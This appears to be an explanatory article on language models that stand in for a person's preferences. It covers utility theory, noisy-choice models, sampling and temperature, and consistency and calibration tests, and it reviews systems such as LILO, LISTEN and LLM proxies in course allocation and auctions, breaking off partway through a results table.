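# Language models as stand-ins for a person's preferences: comparisons, scores and repeated sampling

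## What it means for a model to answer for someone else

A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, can answer questions about what a particular person would like, and developers have begun to build software on such answers. The person writes a few sentences about what they want. The software asks the model which options that person would prefer, or how much they would pay for them, and then ranks, picks or recommends options. People seldom have a formula for what they want, and comparing hundreds of options by hand is slow and error-prone, so *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) hands most of the comparing to a model. Engineers have the same problem when tuning a machine-learning system, where they may have to weigh accuracy against training time and memory. This is one of the cases *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues,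 2025) is meant for.

The decision maker is the person whose preferences should settle a choice. A stand-in is a model that answers preference questions as that person would.

### A traveller and a list of flights

Suppose a traveller writes: "I'd like to keep the fare down, but I'll pay extra to avoid a long connection. I really don't want to land in the middle of the night." These two sentences are her preference description. A search returns 400 itineraries, and a model has to choose one.

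The case is invented but close to real experiments. Jovine and colleagues used lists of 216 and 903 itineraries, with one written description for each list. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave models two-sentence flight descriptions.

Three of the 400 flights are enough to work with:

| Flight | Fare | Journey | Lands | Most she would pay | Utility |
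|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $220 | 9 hours, one stop | 7 pm | $290 | 70 |
| B | $310 | 5 hours, non-stop | 3 pm | $400 | 90 |
| C | $260 | 5 hours, non-stop | 1 am | $270 | 10 |

Each flight is an outcome, one of the things being judged. The last column is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Here the number is the most she would pay minus the fare. The traveller probably couldn't write this column down herself, and the model never receives it. The model receives her two sentences and the flight details, and answers questions. The answer to "Would she prefer A or B?" is a pairwise judgement. The answer to "How much would she pay for B?" is a numerical judgement, as is a score out of ten.

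### When a utility function exists

The order of the three flights, B then A then C, is ordinal information, while the sizes of the gaps, 20 between B and A and 60 between A and C, are cardinal information. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would preserve the order but not the sizes of the gaps.

Not every set of preferences fits a utility function, even an ordinal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the standard theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two flights, the traveller finds at least one of them as good as the other (she may find them equal). They are transitive if, whenever she finds B at least as good as A and A at least as good as C, she also finds B at least as good as C. When both conditions hold, we can build an ordinal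 utility function by giving each flight the number of flights on the list, itself included, that the traveller likes no better than it.

A utility function can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a traveller is choosing between flights A, B and C. She compares A with B mainly on fare and prefers A, compares B with C on landing time and prefers B, and compares C with A on journey length and prefers C. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. Her cycle could also cost her money, at least in principle. If she holds a ticket for B, she will pay a small fee to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. She has then paid three fees and holds the ticket she started with. Philosophers call this a money pump and use it to argue that rational preferences must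 be transitive, though some reject that conclusion for cases where different features stand out in different comparisons.

Completeness is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think a rational person may have no view about some pairs of options. But if a prompt accepts only "A" or "B", a model standing in for the traveller will pick one, whether or not she has a preference between them. The model's answers then look complete because of the answer format, so they aren't evidence that her preferences are complete.

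Cardinal information takes more to establish. The classic method is to offer the traveller a choice between flight A for certain and a gamble between B and C, then raise the chance of B until she has no preference between the two offers. If that happens at 75%, and if she values gambles by their average utility, then A's utility is three quarters of the way from C's to B's. This matches the table, where 70 is three quarters of the way from 10 to 90. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, so utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for C, A and B would represent her preferences equally well. A score of 0.75 therefore means little until someone defines what 0 and 1 stand for.

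The gaps between utilities matter when a choice involves risk. If a standby ticket gives her an even chance of B or C, its average utility is 50, below A's 70, so she should take A. If A's utility were 20 instead, the order of the three flights would be the same, but the standby ticket would be the better choice. A stand-in that gets only the order right therefore can't determine which option she should choose.

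### From utilities to noisy choices

People asked to compare two similar flights don't always give the same answer, and neither do models. Statisticians handle this by letting the utility gap set the probability of each answer. The Bradley–Terry model gives every outcome a positive score and makes the chance of choosing B over A equal to B's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If each score is e raised to the power u/s, where u is the utility and s sets how noisy the choices are, the result is the logistic formula:

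P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(B) − u(A)) / s))

The main alternative, the probit formula, starts from a picture of what goes on in a comparison. Each flight's utility registers with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation λ. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2·λ, so

P(B over A) = Φ((u(B) − u(A)) / (√2·λ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Kobalczyk and colleagues use the probit form to fit utilities to a model's pairwise judgements.

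With s at 20, the logistic formula gives B, which leads A by 20, a 73% chance of winning their comparison. A leads C by 60 and has a 95% chance of winning. With λ at 23, the probit formula gives the same 73% for the first pair and 97% for the second. The choice between the formulas rarely matters much except for pairs that are far apart.

The formulas can also be used in reverse to estimate the relative sizes of utility gaps from repeated choices, even though each choice shows only which option was preferred. If B beats A in 73% of comparisons and A beats C in 95%, the gap between A and C must be about three times the gap between B and A. These gaps are measured only in units of noise, so doubling every utility and s leaves the percentages unchanged. Ford and colleagues point out that converting such choices to dollars requires comparisons at varying prices and a fitted choice model. If B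 wins every time, the data show only that the gap is large compared with the noise.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and randomly draws one token according to them. The model can therefore draw different tokens when it is asked the same question in two independent calls. If it writes out its reasoning before answering, an early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

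A setting called temperature controls how much the model's answers vary. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model can answer only "A" or "B", and the score for "B" is higher by 1. At temperature 1 it answers "B" 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score.

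With two possible answers, this is the logistic formula again, with temperature in place of s. But token scores measure how strongly the model tends towards a word, not the traveller's utilities. A developer can raise an answer's probability from 73% to 88% by lowering the temperature, without any change in the traveller's preferences.

Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to changes in server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, which can slightly change the total because computers round as they add. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks.

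Some current models don't let the caller choose a temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a programmer's error message shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. Ford and colleagues requested temperature 1 for four of their six models and left the setting out for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

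The alternative is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times in independent calls and looking at the whole spread of answers. Suppose the software asks 20 times what the traveller would pay for flight B, and the answers range from $320 to $380 with an average of $350. The scatter is sampling variation, and averaging reduces it, with four times as many calls roughly halving the uncertainty in the average. But if she would really pay $400 and further calls keep averaging $350, the $50 difference is persistent error that more calls will not remove.

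### Her preference, the prediction and the model's own leanings

The traveller's preference for B over A is a fact about her. When the model answers "B" to a question about what she would prefer, it is making a prediction, which can be right or wrong. The model also tends to favour some answers whoever the decision maker is. It might favour well-known airlines, non-stop flights, or whichever flight comes first in the prompt.

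Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, studied models' leanings directly, without giving them a user's values to predict. They showed five models pairs of short scenes in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. Some of the results had little to do with morality. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scene set, swapping the order of the scenes changed the ranking of principles or changed where the answers failed to form a ranking.

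A model's own leanings affect its predictions most easily where the description of a person's preferences doesn't cover the choice. The traveller wrote nothing about airlines, so if two flights differ only in airline, the model has to choose on some other basis. That may be a sensible guess about travellers in general, or it may be a habit of the model's. A correct answer doesn't show which, because a model that favours non-stop flights for everybody will be right about this traveller but wrong about someone who likes to break up a long journey. A better check is to rewrite the description so that it states the opposite preference and see whether the answer changes.

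### Self-consistency, calibration and fidelity

A model is self-consistent if a single utility function can reproduce its average answers to different questions. If the stand-in puts the traveller's limit at $290 for A and $400 for B, it should also say that she would pay $110 more for B than for A. None of the six models that Ford and colleagues tested with dollar questions passed in full. The test averages answers over repeats of an identical question, which matters because averaging over varied questions can be misleading. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over different scenes and both presentation orders, four of the five models appeared to have a neat moral ranking, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of scenes.

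A stand-in is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. The confidence can be a number the model states or the share of repeated samples that agree.

Fidelity is how closely the stand-in's answers match the decision maker's own. It matters most to the traveller, and it is the only one of the three tests that directly measures closeness to her. Self-consistency can be measured without any data from her. Calibration requires her answers to check which predictions were right, but a stand-in can be calibrated with almost no information about her.

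A stand-in that always picks the cheaper flight with complete certainty is perfectly self-consistent, because its utility function is the negative of the fare. It ranks the flights A, C, B from best to worst, while the traveller ranks them B, A, C. It gets only one of the three pairs right despite being certain of all three, so it fails on both calibration and fidelity.

A model that chooses between each pair of flights by tossing a coin, and reports 50% confidence every time, is useless as a stand-in for a person. Yet it is calibrated, because it is right about half the time. It is even self-consistent, because a utility function that gives every flight the same number reproduces its average answers.

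A stand-in can also be calibrated when its answers form a cycle. Suppose it picks B over A, A over C, and C over B, each with two-thirds confidence, and two of the three answers are right. Its accuracy matches its stated confidence exactly, but no utility function fits all three answers.

Good fidelity doesn't guarantee good calibration or self-consistency either. A stand-in might match the traveller on 95% of pairs but report 60% confidence every time, which is poor calibration. The traveller may also contradict herself. She might name limits of $290 and $400 when asked about each flight separately, then say B is worth only $60 more when asked to compare them. A stand-in that reproduced all three answers would have perfect fidelity but fail self-consistency. This could happen with real people, because their stated prices are known to shift with the wording of a question. Ford and colleagues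 argue that a designer should ask whether models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, but their study doesn't answer this because it collected no human answers.

Fidelity also depends on what the stand-in is for. A stand-in that estimated her limits at $500 for A, $620 for B and $470 for C would rank the three flights correctly at their current fares, but in an auction it would bid up to $220 more than the seat is worth to her.

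Some of the shortfall in fidelity may come from the written description rather than the model. Jovine and colleagues gave people the same descriptions that the models received and asked them to find the best options. Many of their first choices were not on the writer's own list of favourites. Each list was compared with only four such human attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a few sentences leave out a great deal, and a model that reads them as well as any person could may still book a flight the writer would not have chosen.

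## How systems turn a person's words into a choice

A stand-in only answers questions. Other software has to pick the questions, combine the answers and choose an outcome. The best way to do this depends a lot on whether the options already exist. The traveller's 400 flights are already listed, but an engineer tuning a machine has to run an experiment to get each option and can't run very many.

### One round of LILO

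Kobalczyk and colleagues at Meta and the University of Cambridge built LILO (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization) for the engineer's case. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a process that is slow or expensive to test. The method keeps a running statistical estimate of how good each setting is likely to be.

One of LILO's test problems is the climate of an office. The software controls eight settings, and a simulator turns each combination of settings into five measurements, including the draught, the floor temperature and the share of people likely to be uncomfortable. These five measurements are the outcome, and an office worker is the decision maker. Settings x produce an outcome y = f(x), the worker's utility for that outcome is g(y), and LILO looks for the x that maximises g(f(x)). The software can evaluate f by running the simulator, but it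 has no direct access to g.

Before the first round, the model generates a couple of general questions about goals for the worker to answer. The software then tries eight random combinations of settings. It gives the model a table of the eight outcomes and the conversation so far, and the model generates two more questions. These can be about general goals or particular outcomes, such as which of two is better or what would improve one. The worker answers in prose.

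Kobalczyk and colleagues print part of one such conversation, in which a second language model played the worker. The worker began with a vague statement, "My goal is to keep all metrics within my thermal comfort preferences." When the first model asked for thresholds, the worker complained about draughts at the neck and heat from the ceiling, and said a floor at around 22 to 24°C was comfortable. The model then described two climates that the software had already tried. The worker chose the one with calmer air and a floor at 25.5°C, because the other floor, at 18.5°C, felt too cold.

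Next the model labels pairs of outcomes, including many that the worker never mentioned. For each pair it receives the table, the conversation and its own summary of the feedback, and it must return a line of reasoning and a 0 or a 1, with no option for a tie. Eight outcomes make only 28 pairs, but by the eighth round there are 64 outcomes and 2,016 pairs, so the main experiments cap the labelling at 64 pairs a round. LILO starts the labels afresh each round, so a remark in round five can change the labels for outcomes from round one.

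Finally, the software fits a statistical model of utility to the labels and uses it to pick the next eight combinations of settings.

### The Gaussian process

The labels cover only outcomes that already exist, so the software uses a proxy model to estimate the worker's utility for settings it hasn't tried. In LILO, this model is a Gaussian process.

Imagine one dial instead of eight settings, and a graph with the dial's position along the bottom and the worker's utility up the side. The true curve is unknown. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over the curves it might be, with one defining property: for any handful of dial positions, the utilities at those positions jointly follow a bell curve (a multivariate normal distribution). Specifying one takes an average for each position and a covariance for each pair of positions. The covariances come from a formula known as the kernel.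 A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where σ sets how widely utilities vary and ℓ sets how quickly the connection between two positions fades with distance. Nearby positions have almost the same utility, and distant ones are almost unrelated.

Suppose that every position starts with an estimated utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the utilities at positions P and Q have a correlation of 0.8. If the utility at P turned out to be exactly 1, the estimate for Q would rise to 0.8 and its standard deviation would fall to 0.6. At a faraway position with a correlation of 0.1, the estimate would rise only to 0.1 and the standard deviation would hardly change.

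LILO, however, observes only labels such as "P over R", not utilities. The probit formula from the previous section links these labels to the curve. If P and R have a correlation of 0.5 and an error-free label puts P above R, the estimate for P rises to about 0.4 and the estimate for R falls to about −0.4. If Q's correlation with R is 0.4, the estimate for Q rises to about 0.32, even though Q appears in no comparison. With many noisy labels, the exact distribution of the utilities is no longer a bell curve, so the software finds the most probable set of utilities and fits a bell curve around it. This shortcut is called the Laplace approximation.

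This design assumes that similar settings give the worker similar utility, which is reasonable for an office climate. It also assumes that wrong labels are random and more common when two outcomes are close, which is harder to accept. If the language model wrongly infers that the worker wants a very warm floor, its mistakes will all favor a warmer floor, and more labels will make the Gaussian process more confident about the wrong curve.

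### Which pairs to compare, and what to try next

Every label costs computation, so LILO has a rule for picking informative pairs, the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. For two outcomes it is

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}]

The E stands for an average over the proxy model's uncertainty about g. If the two estimates are μ₁ and μ₂, and the difference between the utilities has standard deviation θ, this works out as

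μ₁Φ(d) + μ₂Φ(−d) + θφ(d), where d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/θ

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

Two outcomes with estimates of 60 and 58, each with an independent standard deviation of 20, have an EUBO of about 70. This is well above either estimate because there is a good chance that at least one outcome is much better than its estimate. Two outcomes at 65 and 64 with standard deviations of 2 get about 66, because little is left to learn about them. Two at 20 and 18 with standard deviations of 20 get about 30. There is plenty to learn about them, but it hardly matters which of two bad offices is worse. The rule selects the first pair because it has the highest EUBO.

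LILO picks its first few pairs at random and then uses a batch version of EUBO, refitting the Gaussian process after about every four labels. EUBO's advantage over random pairs grew when Kobalczyk and colleagues cut the number of labels, and random pairs would be good enough with a large labelling budget.

EUBO picks which existing outcomes to compare. To choose new settings, LILO uses expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best outcome so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best outcome so far has a utility of 65. A candidate with an estimated utility of 62 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of about 0.06. A candidate with an estimate of 58 and a standard deviation of 20 has an expected improvement of about 5, so the software tries the second. LILO uses a "noisy" version of the rule because the utility of the best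 outcome so far is itself an estimate.

### How well LILO searched

Kobalczyk and colleagues built the ten test problems in their main benchmark by combining five processes (the office climate, two car-crash simulators, a catalogue of 15,625 neural-network designs and a synthetic function) with different utility functions. They ran each problem 32 times. Each run had eight rounds, with two messages from the decision maker per round. Llama 3.3 70B was the stand-in and also simulated every decision maker, using a written description of the true utility function and a table of true utilities.

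In experiments, LILO found better outcomes than four other methods, especially in the early rounds. Two of these methods got numerical feedback. One received two error-free comparisons per round, and the other received the exact utilities of two outcomes. The remaining two used the same conversation as LILO but let the language model propose the new settings itself. They sometimes started well, when the measurements had familiar meanings, but improved little after that.

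A smaller comparison, with 30 runs per problem, shows roughly how large the differences are. All three problems use the synthetic process, and each number is the best true utility found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the decision maker wants | Round | LILO | Two comparisons per round | Two exact utilities per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements near an ideal point | 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
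| | 8 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Every measurement high | 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | 8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Every measurement past a threshold | 2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | 8 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

By round eight, the lead over exact utilities has disappeared in two of the three problems. It remains in the first, where the decision maker's opening message listed the ideal value of every measurement. Utility in that problem is closeness to those values, so one sentence revealed nearly the whole function. Real people can sometimes be that specific, but the office worker's vague opening is probably more typical.

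Kobalczyk and colleagues limited LILO to one message per round and gave competing methods between 1 and 16 comparisons or exact utilities. In the early rounds, the one message did as well as 8 to 16 comparisons. A sentence such as "nothing matters until the floor is warm enough" settles hundreds of pairs at once, instead of the single pair that a comparison settles. But writing a careful paragraph takes longer than clicking, and the researchers say the two kinds of effort are hard to compare.

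In runs of 16 rounds, the methods with numerical feedback caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what a model can learn from text in its prompt. Another reason may be that each true comparison adds a fact about the decision maker, whereas LILO infers all its extra labels from the same conversation, so errors in the model's interpretation remain in them.

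The size of LILO's lead also depended on the search rule. Thompson sampling draws one random curve from the Gaussian process and tries the settings where that curve peaks. With this rule, LILO did only about as well as the method with exact utilities.

LILO can also use advice that people would struggle to put into a formula. When the decision maker gave a hint about promising settings or explained what the measurements meant, the model proposed the first batch instead of a random draw, and the search started from a better point. Because the Gaussian process works on settings rather than outcomes, the outcomes don't have to be numbers. In one experiment, LILO tuned four settings of a program that summarises news articles, and the model compared the summaries directly. LILO matched the numerical methods at their largest feedback budgets.

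### Choosing from a list with LISTEN

LISTEN, a system by Jovine and colleagues, is for cases like the traveller's, where the options already exist and the decision maker writes one preference description and gets no follow-up questions. It spreads the work over a fixed number of model calls, 25 in the main tests, because a long list may not fit in a single prompt and the model would have to weigh hundreds of options at once. LISTEN has two versions.

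In LISTEN-U the model never picks an item. It writes a weight for each numerical attribute, and the software rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, multiplies by the weights, adds up and finds the top item. The model then sees that item in full, with its real values and any text, and revises the weights. Here is how that might go with the three flights from the previous section, if the model first cares mostly about fare, then notices A's nine-hour journey, then notices that C lands at 1 am:

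| Weights on fare, journey time, landing time | A | B | C | Top flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, −0.2, 0 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.36 | A |
| −0.4, −0.6, 0 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.18 | C |
| −0.4, −0.6, −0.5 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.68 | B |

With the third set of weights, LISTEN-U finds the flight the traveller wants, but it does so by penalising every hour of lateness equally. Landing at 7 pm therefore counts as worse than landing at 3 pm, although the traveller only objected to the middle of the night. LISTEN-U assumes that a weighted sum can put the right item on top, and that the model can work out suitable weights by looking at one item at a time.

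LISTEN-T is a tournament. The software draws a random batch of items and the model picks the best one. This repeats until one model call remains, in which the model chooses among the batch winners. LISTEN-T doesn't use a formula, so the model can apply a rule like "not in the middle of the night" directly. The design assumes that the model can pick a good item out of a few dozen and that the random batches include the good items.

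To test both versions, Jovine and colleagues had a person with experience of each task write a description and then rank a small set of the most relevant options by hand. There were four tasks:

| Task | Options | Options ranked by the expert | Random weighted sums that reach the expert's list | Chance that the tournament draws the expert's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.15% | 14% |
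| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.25% | 58% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 5.5% | nearly 100% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 34% | 98% |

The last column follows from the main tests' use of 24 batches of 32 items. In most runs on the exam task, the batches did not include the best timetable, but they had about an 82% chance of including at least one of the eleven on the expert's list. An item on the list scores its rank divided by the number of options (lower is better), so the sixteenth-best Chicago flight gets 0.018, while every item off the list gets about 0.5. The average score therefore mostly reflects how often a method picks an item on the list, and only weakly reflects whether it finds the favourite.

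Jovine and colleagues ran each version 40 times per task with Llama 3.3 70B and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both versions tended to beat a random pick, an equal-weight average of the numerical attributes, and a single call that ranked the whole list. LISTEN-T was the steadier of the two. Its batch size made little difference except on the Ithaca flights, where bigger batches helped. The people given the same descriptions and a tool for sorting and filtering had more uneven results. The best did very well, but LISTEN chose options from the expert's list more consistently.

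LISTEN-U did best on tasks where a simple weighted sum can easily rank an item from the expert's list first. Jovine and colleagues measure this by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights and counting how often the top item is on the list, a share they call concordance. The Chicago flights have very low concordance because no single weight on departure time can express the traveller's preferences. The traveller would leave on Friday only after 12:30 pm and preferably after 3:30 pm, or else as early as possible on Saturday, and wouldn't pay more than $400. LISTEN-U may fall behind on tasks like this, and the remedy is to change the description or the formula. Good weights may still exist when concordance is low, because random weights often have the wrong sign, rewarding high fares for instance, and a model that reads the description should avoid most of those.

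A test on the headphones task directly examined the effect of hard constraints. The original description required over-ear, wireless headphones with active noise cancellation, a microphone and at least 30 hours of battery life. A softer version turned such demands into preferences. With that version, concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244, LISTEN-U improved markedly, and LISTEN-T did about as well as before. This makes sense because a weighted sum can't enforce a minimum, since enough good reviews can always make up for a short battery life. But the softer description also changed what the student wanted. It favoured heavier headphones and treated price as unimportant, while the original used price to break ties. Some of LISTEN-U's gain may have come from those changes.

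The most awkward result for LISTEN came from a test that removed the preference description and kept only the model's assigned role and the attribute definitions. With Llama, the description helped LISTEN-T on all four tasks and generally helped LISTEN-U. With Gemini, the results with and without the description mostly overlapped, and it clearly helped only LISTEN-T on the Ithaca flights and LISTEN-U on the softer headphones task. Some definitions already specify that lower is better, and it is easy to guess that students dislike back-to-back exams, so Gemini may have scored well by picking what most people would like.

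### Proxies in course allocation and auctions

When many people want the same seats or goods, dividing them up takes a mechanism, which is a set of rules for collecting everyone's preferences and deciding who gets what. The number of possible bundles grows so fast with the number of items that people can't evaluate them all, so several research groups have had a language model answer the mechanism's questions in each person's place.

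Business schools such as Wharton and Columbia allocate courses with a system called Course Match, in which students score individual courses and mark pairs that go well or badly together. Students often make mistakes when using it. A later version also asks them to compare whole timetables. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces those comparisons with one paragraph written by the student and about 300 comparisons made by a language model. A neural network starts from the student's scores and learns from the model's answers how much the student values different timetables. In simulations, this raised the value of the student's timetable by 19.3% over using the scores alone, while 20 comparisons by the student raised it by 14.2%. In 26% of runs, the simulated student did worse than with the scores alone. Every course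 had unlimited seats, so the experiment tested how well the system learned preferences, without competition for places.

The model got only about 72% of the comparisons right, even with a template that made it list each timetable's courses, then their complements and substitutes, before choosing. Without the template, it got about 60% right and the gain almost disappeared. Because the model made so many errors, Soumalias and colleagues trained the network with a capped penalty, so that a few badly wrong answers can't dominate. They prove that the student's true utilities minimise this penalty as long as the model is right more than half the time.

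In practice that threshold is too generous. When simulated answers that were right 55% of the time replaced the model's, the student ended up with a timetable worth 14% less than with no proxy at all. At 60% accuracy there was a gain of 4%, and at 70% a gain of 26.5%. The real model was slightly more accurate than that but produced a smaller gain. The simulated errors were independent of one another, so a real model's errors may do more damage because they are not independent, though the margins of error overlap a little.

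A proxy has to do more in an auction, because it must put a monetary value on what its bidder wants. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of six items, such as tablets and headphones, to people who might want any combination. Each bidder has a proxy that keeps a list of bundles and their values. The auctioneer computes an allocation and prices from these lists and asks each proxy whether its bidder is satisfied. If not, the proxy updates its list and the auctioneer tries again. A conventional proxy fills the list by asking the bidder about one bundle after another. The model-based proxy also estimates values for bundles it never asked about.

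Huang and colleagues measured efficiency, the total value of what the bidders received as a percentage of the highest total possible. The conventional proxy needed ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency. A proxy that estimated the missing values needed four, and one that began with an open question in plain language needed two. The proxies and the bidders all ran on GPT-4o mini, and the design assumes bidders tell their proxies the truth.

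An overestimate could make a bidder pay more than a bundle is worth to them, so the proxy multiplies every estimated value by 0.75. This protects the bidder only if the estimate is less than a third too high. If the traveller would pay $400 for flight B, an estimate of $500 leads the proxy to offer up to $375, but an estimate of $600 leads it to offer up to $450. To rely less on the estimates as the auction goes on, a hybrid version switches to the conventional questions after ten rounds and shrinks the remaining estimates by 5% each round. It eventually reaches the most efficient allocation. The hybrid needed about ten more interactions than the conventional proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly, because the model had used some of its early questions badly.

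Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tried an allocation proxy on real people. They asked 781 online workers to describe the kinds of task they enjoy and then rank 50 tasks. A model turned each description into cardinal utilities by judging gambles between tasks, much like the method in the previous section. The utilities went into a mechanism that gives everyone a budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task. This mechanism requires cardinal utilities, not just a ranking. Two simpler mechanisms used the workers' own answers. In one, workers chose in random order according to their rankings, and in the other, each worker applied for a single task.

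Two days later, 704 of the workers came back and chose among the tasks that the three mechanisms had assigned them, without knowing which was which. Where few people had wanted the same tasks, they tended to choose the tasks from the single application. Where competition was heavy, they leaned towards those from the model's utilities or from the random-order mechanism. This is better evidence than a simulation because the workers themselves judged the results. But it doesn't isolate the quality of the model's answers, because the mechanism changed along with the source of the preferences. Rusak and colleagues didn't run the artificial-money mechanism on utilities that the workers had stated themselves. They had used a model because such numbers are hard to get from people.

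## Summaries the model writes of a person's feedback

LILO's labels depend on how the model interprets the conversation, so LILO has the model write down its interpretation before making any comparisons. The model receives the table of outcomes and every question and answer so far, and condenses the answers into a description of the decision maker's goals. Kobalczyk and colleagues instruct it to make this feedback summary "as quantitative as possible". LILO then adds the summary to the prompt for each pairwise judgement, just below the full conversation.

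The summary contains no new information about the person, because everything in it is either from the conversation or the model's guess. Any benefit must come from interpreting the feedback once, in advance. Kobalczyk and colleagues say only that the step brought "slight improvements" to the model's estimates. They publish tests of LILO with different amounts of feedback, search rules and language models, but no comparison with and without the summary. Their conversations were also short, with 18 answers by the end of the eighth round, so there was little to summarize.

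### How a vague wish becomes a number

The traveller's two sentences about fares, connections and night landings contain no numbers. A model with instructions to be quantitative has to supply them, perhaps by putting a dollar price on each hour of travel and on a night landing. Adding those prices to the fare gives each flight a total cost, and the lowest total wins:

| Prices in the summary | A | B | C | Order |
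|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour, $150 for a night landing | $490 | $460 | $560 | B, A, C |
| $20 an hour, $150 for a night landing | $400 | $410 | $510 | A, B, C |
| $30 an hour, $40 for a night landing | $490 | $460 | $450 | C, B, A |

All of these summaries are consistent with her two sentences, but only the first reproduces her real order. Flight A is $90 cheaper than B and takes four hours longer, so A ranks above B only if the summary includes a value for her time below $22.50 an hour. C is $50 cheaper than B but lands at night, and they are otherwise the same, so C ranks above B whenever the value given for avoiding a night landing is below $50. Avoiding one is actually worth $130 to her.

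A cut-off can be worse than a wrong price. "Fare no higher than $300" would rule out her favourite flight for being $10 over. Similarly, LILO's office worker called 22 to 24°C comfortable for a floor but then chose one at 25.5°C. A summary that turned that range into a requirement would rule out the floor they chose.

LILO keeps the full conversation in the prompt, so the model can still detect that the person never named a limit. But a definite number in the summary is easier to apply than a phrase like "keep the fare down", and Kobalczyk and colleagues don't report which one the model follows when they conflict.

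### What a summary can fix, and what it can lose

Even an invented number in a summary can make the labels more consistent. Without one, the model might treat a three-hour connection as long in one call and acceptable in the next, and the resulting labels might not fit any utility function. A summary that sets the limit at three hours removes this source of conflict and makes the Gaussian process easier to fit, but all the calls that use the summary share its mistakes.

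Leaving numbers out also causes problems. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, asked people to edit summaries of articles for a particular audience. In one group, GPT-4o kept a running list of each person's apparent preferences and used it to write the next summary. It correctly noted that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but the note included no lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter. The software could have counted those lengths, whereas the traveller's $20 an hour would be a guess. LILO's instruction to be quantitative doesn't distinguish between counted numbers and guesses.

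In the same experiment, the running list was the only method whose output moved closer to people's edited versions over ten articles. Showing GPT-4o the last five edits produced no clear improvement. But only 8 of the 30 participants were in the running-list group, and all of them seemed to edit mostly by deleting sentences, so this is weak evidence for the list.

The case for summarising is stronger when the history is long and full of irrelevant detail. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that predicts how persuasive a person will find a message. The predictor did substantially worse with raw history than with a profile generated from retrieved relevant records, and adding more raw records sometimes reduced its accuracy.

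A summary can easily omit exceptions. *EXACT* (2026) describes a user who preferred the longer, more detailed answer to one prompt and the shorter answer to another. The summary "prefers detailed answers" would be wrong about one of these choices, and "prefers a balance of detail and brevity" wouldn't predict either.

A summary can also miss a change of mind. If the traveller mentions in round five that her employer is paying, anyone reading the conversation would see that this replaces her remark about the fare, but a summary might list a low fare and a short journey as equal goals. LILO bases each round's summary on all the feedback so far, which gives the model a chance to catch the change, but the instructions don't cover newer remarks that contradict older ones. Using the raw history doesn't solve this by itself, since the old remarks stay in it. *LettinGo* (2025), a paper on a system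 that writes profiles for recommending products, found that shorter histories can reflect recent preferences better.

Summaries can also contain plain errors. *RLPF* (2024) found that models without special training often copied items from a user's history or made up items that weren't in it, such as *The Godfather*.

### Summaries compared with past choices

The published test closest to LILO's step uses the same language model as LILO, Llama 3.3 70B. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had the model predict which of two chatbot answers a real person had chosen. The model received a written persona it had inferred from that person's earlier choices, a selection of those choices with its own reasoning about them, both, or neither. The choices came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots,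 and from PRISM, a dataset that focuses on values and controversial topics. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions; guessing would get 50%.

| Model and dataset | Neither | Persona | Past choices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
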